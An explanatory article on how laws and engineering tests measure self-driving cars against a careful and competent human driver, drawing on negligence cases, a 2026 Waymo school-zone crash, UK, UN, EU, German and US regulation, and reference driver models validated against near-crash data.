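# Should self-driving cars drive like a careful human? The reasonable-driver standard and the limits of giving way

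## What does it mean to judge a self-driving car by a human driver?

A self-driving car is a car with an automated driving system, the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is on, with nobody supervising. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, runs several thousand of them on public roads. Several recent laws define how well such a car must drive by comparing it with an imaginary human driver who is skilled, sober and attentive. British law calls this person the careful and competent driver. People use the comparison in at least three different ways, and a car can do well on one and badly on another.

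A self-driving car is passing a row of parked vans that hide the pavement on an ordinary street. A child might run out from between two of them, and so might an adult who has watched these cars for months and is sure this one will brake.

The car's sensors cannot see the child behind the vans, so its designers must decide how slowly it should pass when it has almost no information about who is there, or whether anyone is. The adult knows a good deal about the car, so the designers must also decide how much it should give way to people who can predict what it will do and plan around it. The two decisions affect each other, because a car that crawls past the vans for the child's sake also makes it safer for the adult to step out. But the reasons behind them are different, and treating "be more careful" as the answer to both can easily lead to mistakes.

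### The reasonable-person standard

In Britain, the United States and other common-law countries, someone injured by a car will usually sue for negligence. The claimant must show that the driver owed a duty of care, that the driver breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Duty is rarely in dispute, since all drivers owe care to other road users. The argument is usually about breach, which courts decide by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances with the same information. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person*, takes the classic wording from an English judgment of 1856, which defines negligence as failing to do what a reasonable man would do, or doing what he would not.

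The words "with the same information" matter because courts judge drivers on what they could have known at the time. In the High Court's *Jessica Rose Gadsby v Julie Hayes (formerly Emms)* (2024), a 12-year-old girl had stepped onto a pedestrian crossing in Leicester while the lights were green for traffic. The driver had already slowed to between 15 and 20 mph and was about 1.25 seconds away. The girl suffered a broken thigh, a broken wrist and head injuries. Her lawyers argued that the driver should have been doing 10 mph or less. The judge accepted that the girl would have escaped these injuries at that speed, but dismissed the claim because nothing visible beforehand had required a reasonable driver to approach a green light at 10 mph. An expert for the girl had suggested that a driver in that place should have been ready to react in 0.6 to 0.7 seconds, which the judge called "a counsel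 of perfection". English judges warn themselves in these cases against measuring drivers by an ideal driver and against using "20/20 hindsight".

The UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) concerned a similar accident with a different result. On a winter evening a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a stopped school minibus, into the path of a car doing 50 mph. The trial judge found that the driver could not have reacted in time once she appeared, but that he was still negligent. The bus had been in view for at least 200 metres with its hazard lights on, and he should have slowed to between 30 and 40 mph. At a reasonable speed he would have arrived a moment later, when the girl was already out of his way. Nobody disputed those findings in the Supreme Court, which considered only how far the girl's own carelessness should reduce her damages.

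The two drivers differ in what each could have worked out before the child moved. In the High Court's *Rainford v Lawrenson* (2014), another case about a schoolgirl at a bus stop, the judge quoted the usual test. Taking no precaution is negligent if the danger is "reasonably apparent", but failing to take extraordinary precautions is not negligent if the danger is a mere possibility that would never occur to a reasonable person. A stopped school bus with its hazard lights on is good evidence of children whom the driver cannot see. A row of parked vans is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on the street and the hour. A driver can therefore be careless before anyone appears. Someone who races past the vans outside a school and hits nobody has driven just as badly as someone who does the same and hits a child, although only the second will have to pay damages.

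The standard sets no fixed numbers. The speeds in *Gadsby* apply only to that crossing, at that time of day, with the lights at green. Lawyers call this a standard as opposed to a rule, and Gardner defends the practice by arguing that any fixed rule will cover some cases it should not and miss others that it should cover. A standard suits a judge, who looks at one accident afterwards, but is less convenient for an engineer, who has to put a speed into the software beforehand.

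### Why the imagined driver is not the average one

On Gardner's account, the reasonable person is the justified person, someone with good enough reasons for what he does. This can set him apart from the average person, who, as *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) points out, may occasionally text while driving. The reasonable person would not. He can still make reasonable mistakes, but he cannot excuse himself by pointing to what everyone else does. Gardner quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who held in 1932 that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

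For driving, the gap between normal and reasonable is large. The average driver is a statistical measure of everyone who drives, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A car could be safer than that average simply because it is never drunk, and still drive in a way that no court would accept from a sober human. In their 2022 report on automated vehicles, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales treated "safer than the average human driver" and "as safe as a competent and careful driver" as separate options. A third was a human driver who does not cause an accident through his own fault. Britain chose the careful and competent driver, which the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes as the legal benchmark already used for human drivers.

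### Crash rates, driving style and single crashes

Even with the imagined driver fixed, there remains the question of what to compare.

The statistical comparison counts crashes per mile. A self-driving fleet passes if it has fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen point out that it is hard to make the miles comparable. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile differs by a factor of about five between the safest and the most dangerous type of road, so a fleet that keeps to easy roads will look good against a national average because of the roads it uses. Deaths are also rare, at roughly one per 74 million miles in the American figures Koopman and Widen cite, so evidence about them takes hundreds of millions of miles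 to build up. Evidence about injuries and minor damage comes sooner.

The behavioural comparison looks at how the car drives, whether or not anything goes wrong, so a car could fail it without hitting anything. Some engineers call good driving in this sense "roadmanship". *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) describes a car with good roadmanship as one that drives predictably, avoids creating hazards and responds well to hazards that others create. The UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* takes a similar approach, basing the draft principles on the behaviour of careful and competent drivers, such as how they anticipate hazards and deal with other road users.

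In the case-by-case comparison, we take one crash and ask whether a good driver would have avoided it. This is closest to what a court does, and a real version of the parked-vans scene shows how much the answer depends on how we set up the comparison. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a 9-year-old girl crossing the street between queued vehicles near her school. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, gives the car's speed as 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

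In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), published within days of the crash, Waymo reported that its car had braked to under 6 mph before contact and that, by its computer model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. But the comparison appears to take the car's approach as given and to test only what happened after she came into view. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation, the American road safety regulator NHTSA asked about the approach, specifically whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the drop-off hour and the children nearby. Koopman similarly argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that calling a crash unavoidable can be unconvincing if a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risk in the setting.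 He also observed, in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

*Jackson* supports Koopman's view, since the driver in that case lost because of how fast he was going before the girl appeared. But it does not show that the Waymo car was at fault. The car was going at about the speed the judge in *Gadsby* found acceptable, though in a different setting, and the NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its account in March 2026.

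Suppose a company's cars pass parked vans at the 30 mph speed limit, even outside schools. A child steps out 12 metres ahead of one of the cars. The car begins to brake after 0.2 seconds, slows at 7 metres per second squared, and hits the child at about 16 mph. An attentive human driving at 30 mph who needed a full second to react would have travelled more than 13 metres before braking, and so would have hit the child at full speed. From the moment the child appears, the machine does far better than this driver. But a careful driver who had slowed to 15 mph because of the school would have stopped in about 10 metres, before reaching the child, even with the same one-second reaction.

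Suppose also that the fleet injures 40 pedestrians in a year, where average drivers on the same streets would have injured 100. The fleet passes the statistical test, but it fails the behavioural test every school day, even when no child steps out. It passes the case-by-case test if the comparison begins when the child appears, but fails if the comparison begins when the school comes into view.

Self-driving cars can also have a bad crash rate without being at fault in any single crash. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. The trailing driver is at fault every time, but the crash rate still counts against the robotaxis. They also insist that a good overall record should not excuse a bad individual case. Someone who saves a thousand lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Some people dispute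 whether a machine should be judged against a human at all.

### Harm minimisation and maximal altruism

All of this concerns how much care the car must take. It leaves open how much the car should give up for others when their interests conflict with those of its passengers. Two policies on this question sound alike but differ.

Harm minimisation is the rule that the car should choose the action with the lowest expected harm, summed over everyone affected. Expected harm means the size of each possible injury multiplied by its probability. If *C* is the expected harm to the people in the car and *O* the expected harm to everybody else, the car should choose the action with the smallest *C* + *O*, so an injury to a passenger counts the same as an equally severe injury to someone outside the car.

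Maximal altruism is the policy of always giving way and taking on the burden oneself when that spares another road user, whatever that person is doing. In its pure form, it means choosing the action with the smallest *O* and ignoring *C*.

Suppose the adult steps out from behind the vans, and the car can either brake in its lane or swerve into a van. Braking carries a small risk of clipping him, which we can score as an expected harm of 1, and no risk to the passengers. Swerving removes his risk but exposes the passengers to an expected harm of 5. Harm minimisation favours braking, because 1 is less than 5, while maximal altruism favours swerving. If braking left the man with an expected harm of 8, both policies would favour swerving, which is one reason people confuse them.

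Harm minimisation can therefore also be hard on passengers. The Ethics Centre notes that it might require a car to let its own occupants be injured or killed when doing nothing would have left them unhurt, and that few people would buy such a car, even if they wanted everyone else to have one. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) contrasts harm minimisation with always protecting the occupants, which amounts to ignoring *O*. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* proposes keeping harm minimisation but adding constraints that reflect people's rights and claims.

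Most encounters on a street involve no injury. The adult steps out, the car brakes, and the passengers lose a few seconds and perhaps spill some coffee. Harm minimisation gives little guidance about lost seconds, whereas maximal altruism would have the car give them up every time. Under both policies, the car also responds to the man's position in the road without making any allowance for why he is there.

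### Why a fleet is easier to learn than a driver

A pedestrian's reason for being in the road matters because he may be exploiting the car, which means changing his behaviour to gain from its known readiness to give way. An adult who steps out because the car is sure to brake is exploiting it, but a child who runs out without thinking is not. Game theorists study this kind of contest as the game of chicken, in which each side prefers that the other give way and both do worst if neither does.

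Pedestrians can exploit a driver's willingness to give way only if they can predict it, and individual human drivers are hard to predict. A pedestrian who sees one driver stop learns only about that driver, whom he will probably never meet again. Over the years he may learn that most drivers in his town stop, but he stays on the pavement because he cannot tell from the kerb whether the next one is looking at a phone.

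A fleet removes much of that uncertainty. NHTSA estimated in January 2026 that 3,067 Waymo cars were running the same generation of driving system as the one in Santa Monica. People who see one of them brake for somebody learn something about all the others, and can tell people who have never seen one. Koopman and Widen write that having the same computer driver in every vehicle lets the whole fleet learn from one car's experience, but also lets a single defect cause failures everywhere. In June 2026, for example, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. A habit of giving way also spreads through a fleet, but it isn't a defect in any one car and may look like good driving until enough people have noticed it.

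## What do current laws require of the car?

One driving system controls a whole fleet, so a government can examine it once, before any of the cars carries a passenger. European countries and Britain do this through type approval, in which an authority checks a design against technical rules and the manufacturer can sell it only if it passes. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly acts after something has gone wrong. An official who approves a car in advance has a harder job than a judge in one respect, because there is no accident yet to examine.

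### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car along a motorway without supervision, but the person in the driver's seat must take over when the system signals. While switched on, the system must minimise risks at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that the regulation defines "unreasonable" risk but not safety or risk itself. Risk is unreasonable if its overall level for the driver, passengers and other road users is higher than in a manual car driven competently and carefully. A lane-keeping system can therefore have some crashes and still comply, but the regulation also forbids it to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

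The limit on overall risk requires the statistical comparison, while the ban on preventable collisions requires the case-by-case one. A system with a very low crash rate could therefore still violate the ban through a single preventable crash. An annex provides models of human drivers to help judge single crashes. According to the annex, automated systems will prevent only some of the collisions that a competent human could not.

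### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 does not cover parked vans on a city street. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, approved two broader texts for systems that can do all of the driving. Both have the same technical requirements, but UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's type approvals, while Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of an online library of vehicle regulations, show that twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, supported Global Technical Regulation 26 and three countries abstained.

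Neither text bound manufacturers immediately. The United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice on 30 July that gives governments six months to object to Regulation 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter expected wait of about a month. The global technical regulation has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

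Regulation 185 requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, but only as a "general concept", a phrase quoted in the British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). It does not define that level with a table of speeds or reaction times. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the new texts rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars on the road, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

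A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The law firm Sidley calls it the draft's "center of gravity" in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). For the parked vans, a manufacturer might claim that its car passes hidden pavements near schools at least as safely as a careful driver would. It could argue that the car always goes slowly enough to stop within the distance at which a child might appear. It could offer thousands of simulated encounters, track tests with a dummy, and records from public roads as evidence. An official could then challenge any part of this, for instance by asking whether the simulated brakes behave like real brakes on a wet road, and demand further tests.

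The regulation also has firmer requirements. According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, the car must comply with traffic rules, avoid collisions and cope with failures of its own equipment. The manufacturer must keep reporting serious incidents after approval, and each car must carry a recorder for safety data.

The UN working groups are writing guidance for officials and manufacturers on what counts as proof that a car matches a careful human. An amendment from July 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers use either or both of two approaches, without presuming one to be better. They could compare the car's results with those of a reference driver, which is a model of a human driver, or they could identify how careful drivers behave and show that the car behaves the same way. In either case, they should explain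 how they defined a careful driver, account for differences between countries, and select any data on human drivers with care.

The choice could matter a good deal to the imaginary company whose cars pass schools at 30 mph. The company could choose to compare its car with a reference driver, in a simulation that starts when the child steps out. It would then avoid being judged against a list of careful behaviour that includes slowing down near schools. An alert official could refuse such a favourable comparison, but nothing in the amendment as summarised rules it out.

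This guidance is still a draft, and its wording on the careful driver could still change before adoption. At their session of 14 to 18 September 2026, the experts sent a revised version to the World Forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

### The Automated Vehicles Act

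Britain had been arguing about the same standard for several years. Everyone the Law Commissions consulted agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they were divided over the Commissions' three options. In their 2022 report, the Commissions recommended legislation requiring the transport secretary to publish a standard. The government of the day proposed the competent and careful driver as that standard, with 56% of respondents in favour and 39% against.

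Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A car satisfies the Act's "self-driving test" only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The Act defines safe travel as travel to "an acceptably safe standard", and legal travel as travel with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The transport secretary must write a Statement of Safety Principles to settle what is acceptably safe. Its two aims are that authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads should be safer with these cars than without them.

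A self-driving fleet can make the roads safer without matching a careful driver, or the reverse. Suppose that over some distance average drivers injure 100 people and careful drivers injure 60. A fleet that injures 80 makes the roads safer if it replaces average drivers, but it is still worse than a careful driver. A fleet that injures 60 matches the careful driver. But if half of its passengers would otherwise have taken the train, the driving it replaced would have injured only about 50 people, so the fleet has made the roads more dangerous.

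### The draft principles

The government published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026. The Act would allow a higher standard than that of a careful and competent driver, but the draft sets that driver's level as the minimum. Ministers argued that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that requiring more than the UN rules do would delay the cars and their benefits.

The draft has ten principles. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to them when deciding whether to authorise a car, so they are factors to weigh and set no fixed threshold for approval. Several directly concern how the car should treat people around it.

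Under Principle 3, the car should predict, detect and respond to hazards, including potential ones such as a row of parked vans outside a school. A car that never slowed for potential hazards would fit the principle badly.

Principle 5 requires the car to behave predictably, by acting in ways that other road users understand and signalling its intentions clearly. This guards against misunderstanding, but does not address people who understand the car and take advantage of it. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence had already warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around cars that seemed too cautious.

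Under principle 6, self-driving cars should make the roads safer for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. Suppose the cars cut injuries to people in vehicles from 80 to 40 but raise injuries to cyclists from 10 to 20. Total injuries fall from 90 to 60, but the cyclists' risk doubles, so an official would have good grounds for refusing to approve the cars. Once a risk has arisen, the car should also try to minimise the potential for harm. This comes close to harm minimisation, but the draft has no rule for adding up injuries to different people, such as whether a passenger's broken leg counts as much as a pedestrian's.

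Principle 7 adds that the car should be particularly careful and considerate around the people most at risk in a collision, including pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. Whoever applies the principle has to decide how much inconvenience the car's passengers should accept for their sake.

Under Principle 10, the data on human drivers used for comparison should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the traffic rules. This limits what a company can prove with its record abroad. *Automated vehicles* cites Waymo research that found the company's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles in the United States. The government takes this as a sign that current self-driving cars are safer than the average driver. Waymo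 could hardly rely on the figure alone for authorisation in Britain, where the streets and drivers are different.

Since the principles describe behaviour, officials can borrow from the driving test. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that human examiners use into competencies for self-driving cars. In the Netherlands, the vehicle authority RDW is considering a similar method for lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, a much higher standard than driving sober and obeying the rules.

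### Why Britain has no numerical target

Some people wanted a numerical safety target, such as crashing a certain percentage less often than human drivers or matching the safest tenth of them. The government declined, mainly because nobody could check such a target before authorising a car, when the crash statistics would come only after large-scale use.

If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident only that its death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. To show that it beats the American rate of roughly one death per 74 million miles, it would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death. A pilot of 20 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need more than two centuries. Proving that the fleet beats a careful driver, whose death rate is lower than average, would take even longer. The government doubted that early British deployments would be big enough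 to prove even a lower collision rate.

It was also unsure which figure to use for comparison. Risk varies between types of road, official statistics miss some collisions, and problems at some police forces have made local figures unreliable. Statistics will still matter after authorisation, because the Act requires the transport secretary to report every year on how the authorised cars perform. They will also help show whether the cars meet the Act's second aim, which tests of driving behaviour alone cannot establish.

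### What the public takes the phrase to mean

Before publishing the draft, the government commissioned six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants questioned an expert, sorted cards describing road scenarios, and discussed what evidence would persuade them. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that participants found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous but broadly accepted it once they understood that it meant better than average.

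Participants described a careful driver as one who anticipates hazards, stays aware of his surroundings and suits his speed to the conditions. People in rural areas talked more about speed and poor visibility, while people in towns talked about pedestrians. Few thought in terms of casualty figures. These answers support the government's decision to write principles about behaviour, although participants also wanted real-world safety data, checked by someone other than the manufacturer.

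Participants disagreed about how common careful and competent drivers are. Many of the drivers thought most people qualify, whereas many non-drivers said they feel unsafe on the road. When participants looked at accounts of crashes, they often assumed a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. English judges warn themselves against this kind of hindsight. If the public thinks this way about real crashes, a self-driving car could meet the legal standard and still seem to have failed it every time it hits somebody.

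The researchers recommended criteria that would make the benchmark equivalent only to "the standard of the very best drivers". The draft statement is less demanding. It describes a driver better than average and calls for data on people who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Six workshops cannot show what the whole country thinks, and the researchers recommended a nationally representative survey. The statement was still a draft when the consultation closed on 9 September 2026.

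### The European Union and Germany

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a fixed area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves in designated car parks. As published in 2022, the regulation treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations.

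Nolte and colleagues attribute the careful-driver wording to both this regulation and Regulation 157, but the 2022 definition does not contain it. Taken literally, the definition sets the standard at ordinary human driving. The standard may be higher in practice because the definition compares the car with similar services. A driverless shuttle, for example, would have to match shuttles with human drivers, who are mostly professionals. The regulation also requires the car to minimise risk and give priority to protecting human life.

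The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objected to how the EU planned to set the level of safety. Its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)* argued that regulators should decide what is acceptable and manufacturers should show that they comply. In separate comments on a draft, ETSC welcomed the requirement that the car anticipate hazards but complained that the assessment did not explicitly cover this requirement.

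German law is less consistent. Nolte and colleagues found that some passages in the country's 2022 ordinance on autonomous vehicles forbid a vehicle to endanger life and limb at all, and require the authorities to withdraw a permit if they cannot rule out such a danger. No car could meet this standard if it were applied literally. Other passages allow the general risk typical of local traffic, or require test cases that can show the car is safer than human-driven vehicles.

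The ordinance also sets a numerical limit, which British ministers avoided doing. At junctions, the car's time to collision, the time before it would hit another road user if neither changed speed, must stay above three seconds. A manufacturer can depart from this limit if it carries out a systematic safety evaluation. An engineer can program the three-second limit directly, but the exception partly turns the rule back into a standard.

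### The United States

No U.S. federal standard requires a self-driving car to drive as well as a careful human. The United States voted for the global technical regulation in June 2026, but the vote did not change American law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to begin the process of adopting all or part of an established regulation. A country that finds it cannot do so tells the World Forum why in writing.

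American law would make the global text difficult to adopt. Federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can certify their own cars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the American car industry, supported the global text but told NHTSA that the comparison with a competent and careful driver "lacks objective measurement criteria". It wanted measurable tests for particular scenarios. It also objected that traffic law differs from state to state and often calls for judgement, so a federal standard could not simply require cars to obey it.

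Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, wanted enforceable standards. Its submission argued that automated driving systems "should be evaluated as drivers, not merely as vehicle features", according to Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight*. Federal standards have traditionally covered the vehicle while states license the driver, a division that fits poorly when the car drives itself.

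In July 2026 NHTSA began to update its guidance on automated driving, which will remain voluntary for manufacturers. The possible chapters listed in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include safety cases and the driving abilities a car should have. The public can comment until at least July 2027. NHTSA can still investigate defects and oversee recalls, but in the United States the general standard for how carefully a car must drive comes largely from negligence law.

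### What the texts leave undefined

Laws that use the careful driver as a standard define that driver differently. The British draft describes someone sober, attentive and law-abiding. The Dutch authority describes someone fit to train as an examiner, and the researchers who ran the British workshops describe one of the very best drivers on the road. The same car on the same street could meet one of these standards and fail another.

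The laws are also unclear about which kinds of harm count. Nolte and colleagues found that the UN and EU texts focus on death and injury, though they don't state this consistently. The British Act also mentions traffic infractions and inconvenience to the public. If inconvenience counts as a harm, a car that blocks a street out of caution causes harm, and an official has to decide how much inconvenience to accept to make an injury less likely.

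The draft global regulation required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that a flat prohibition ignores unpredictable people and the distance a car needs to stop. The draft also did not settle what counts as causing a collision. For example, a robotaxi that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind by a driver who was following too closely. The driver behind is at fault in the usual sense, but a careful driver in the robotaxi's place would not have braked so hard.

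The car may owe care to animals as well as people. According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the UN definition of other road users. The draft already lists how animals behave on the road, so the car has to take notice of them. Some experts wondered whether the change would require the car to respond to insects, and the working group postponed the decision.

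None of the definitions of the careful driver specifies when the comparison begins, which is the most important gap for the case of the parked vans. Principle 3 of the British draft suggests starting as the car approaches the school. Starting when the child first becomes visible is much easier to simulate, because the official needs to know only how quickly a good driver reacts, not how fast he would have been going.

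## How is a careful driver turned into a test?

Engineers can describe a driver's reactions mathematically in a reference driver model, which they use to test whether a good human driver would have avoided a particular crash. They recreate a traffic situation in a simulator, including the position and speed of everyone involved, and run it once with the self-driving car's software driving and once with the model driving. The car fails if it crashes and the model does not. If both crash, the engineers class the crash as unpreventable and do not count it against the car.

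The result depends heavily on the model. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of the field, warns that a bad reference driver can let an unsatisfactory car through. The car is excused for crashes that the model would also have had, so it is excused for many if the model reacts slowly and almost none if the model has superhuman reflexes. Whoever writes the test therefore has to specify how soon a careful driver notices a danger, how long he takes to start braking, and how hard he brakes.

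### Model 1 in Regulation 157

The annex to *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) uses two models to turn a careful driver into a test for three situations on motorways. In a cut-in, another vehicle suddenly merges in front of the car. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals something slower or stationary. In the third, the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

The regulation calls its older model "Performance model 1", and researchers know it as the competent and careful driver model. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

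1. All vehicles wander a little within their lanes, so Model 1 ignores the other vehicle until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
2. Model 1 then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774*g*, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, which is an emergency stop. Model 1 cannot steer.

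Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) on a motorway. A van ahead in the next lane, travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), starts to move into the car's lane at a sideways speed of 1 metre per second. The gap between them shrinks by 10 metres every second.

In the 1.15 seconds before Model 1 brakes, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres. The gap shrinks by another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and the difference in speed falls to 7.7 metres per second. Full braking removes the remaining difference over another 7.7² / (2 × 7.6) = 3.9 metres. Model 1 therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres at the moment the van strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.

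If the gap at that moment is 25 metres, Model 1 ends up about 4 metres behind the van, so a self-driving car that hits the van fails the test. If the gap is 18 metres, Model 1 hits the van at a relative speed of about 15 mph. The crash counts as unpreventable, so a self-driving car that also hits the van does not fail.

### The Fuzzy Safety Model

Model 1 either does nothing or brakes as hard as it can. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) argues that this leaves out defensive driving, because good drivers often slow down gently in case something happens, and so never reach the emergency. The paper's Fuzzy Safety Model is designed to imitate this habit. The name comes from fuzzy logic, which replaces a yes-or-no answer to a question such as "is this dangerous?" with a degree between 0 and 1.

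The model first checks whether the two vehicles are on course to meet. It compares the time the van needs to cover the sideways distance between them with the time the car needs to pass the van completely. If the van would cover that distance before the car has passed, the model then checks the gap ahead.

It then asks what would happen if the van braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared. A driver with enough room could react after 0.75 seconds and stop behind the van with comfortable braking of 4 metres per second squared. With less room, he would need 6. If *v* is the car's speed and *u* the van's, both in metres per second, the model starts to brake when the gap in metres falls below

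0.75*v* + *v*²/8 − *u*²/14 + 4

and reaches the full comfortable rate when the gap falls below

0.75*v* + *v*²/12 − *u*²/14 + 2.

The four terms are, in order, the distance the car covers during the reaction time, the distance it needs to stop, the distance the van would cover while stopping, and a small margin. For the car and the van in the example, the two gaps are about 110 and 71 metres. At 90 metres, roughly halfway between them, the model brakes at about 2 metres per second squared, which a passenger would barely notice.

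A separate calculation for acute danger tests whether comfortable braking is still enough to avoid hitting the van, assuming the van keeps its speed. In the example, it stops being enough at a gap of 20 metres. Below that the model brakes harder, reaching its maximum of 6 by about 16 metres. This braking is weaker than Model 1's emergency stop, but it starts sooner.

The crash at the 18-metre gap is unpreventable under the regulation's Model 1 but preventable under its Fuzzy Safety Model, which starts braking earlier. The Fuzzy Safety Model responds as soon as the van begins to move sideways, without waiting for it to cover 0.375 metres, and takes 0.75 seconds to start braking, compared with 1.15 for Model 1. It therefore brakes almost 0.8 seconds sooner, when the van is about 14.2 metres ahead instead of 6.5. Even if it never braked harder than the comfortable rate, it would need about 14.1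 metres, so it would just avoid the van.

The model's designers compared it with three others and found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable situations. They also found that their model was the best of the four at classifying real traffic, and these results led to its inclusion in the proposal to amend the regulation. But the results also depend on how engineers describe a situation in numbers, and *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the size of this effect varies with the type of situation, the driver model and the pass criteria.

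### Comparing the models with real drivers

The regulation does not explain where Model 1's numbers come from, although a document from the Japanese car manufacturers' association gives some background. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) was the first published study to test either model on real emergencies, and it tested both on near-crashes.

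Their data came from an American study that fitted cameras, radar and other sensors to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers and recorded their everyday driving for up to three years. They used 38 near-crashes in which a slower vehicle cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. They left out cases where distraction contributed, since the models are supposed to represent attentive drivers, and cases where the volunteer steered away, since the models can only brake.

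For each near-crash, the researchers reconstructed the other vehicle's path from the video. They then removed the volunteer's braking, so the simulated car kept a constant speed until the model being tested decided to brake. As a check, they also ran every case with no reaction at all. This produced 24 crashes, so in the other 14 cases the vehicles would have missed each other anyway.

| | Model 1 | Fuzzy Safety Model |
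|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the volunteer | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the volunteer | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Most of the volunteers (63%) started braking while the other vehicle was still entirely in its own lane. Model 1 did so in only 35% of the cases where it braked. It responds only to how far the other vehicle has moved sideways, and then waits 1.15 seconds however fast that vehicle is moving. During the wait, a vehicle moving sideways at half a metre per second covers less than 0.6 metres, but one moving at 2 metres per second covers 2.3 metres, which puts most of it in the car's lane before the brakes come on. In all three of Model 1's crashes, the other vehicle was moving sideways relatively fast.

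The Fuzzy Safety Model had the opposite problem. In five cases it braked more than two seconds before the volunteer, and in one it braked for a vehicle still two lanes away. It predicts paths well but doesn't account for how soon a collision might happen, so it reacts to a slight drift that might lead to one several seconds later. Its designers had found that in ordinary motorway traffic it often reacted to vehicles that never left their lanes.

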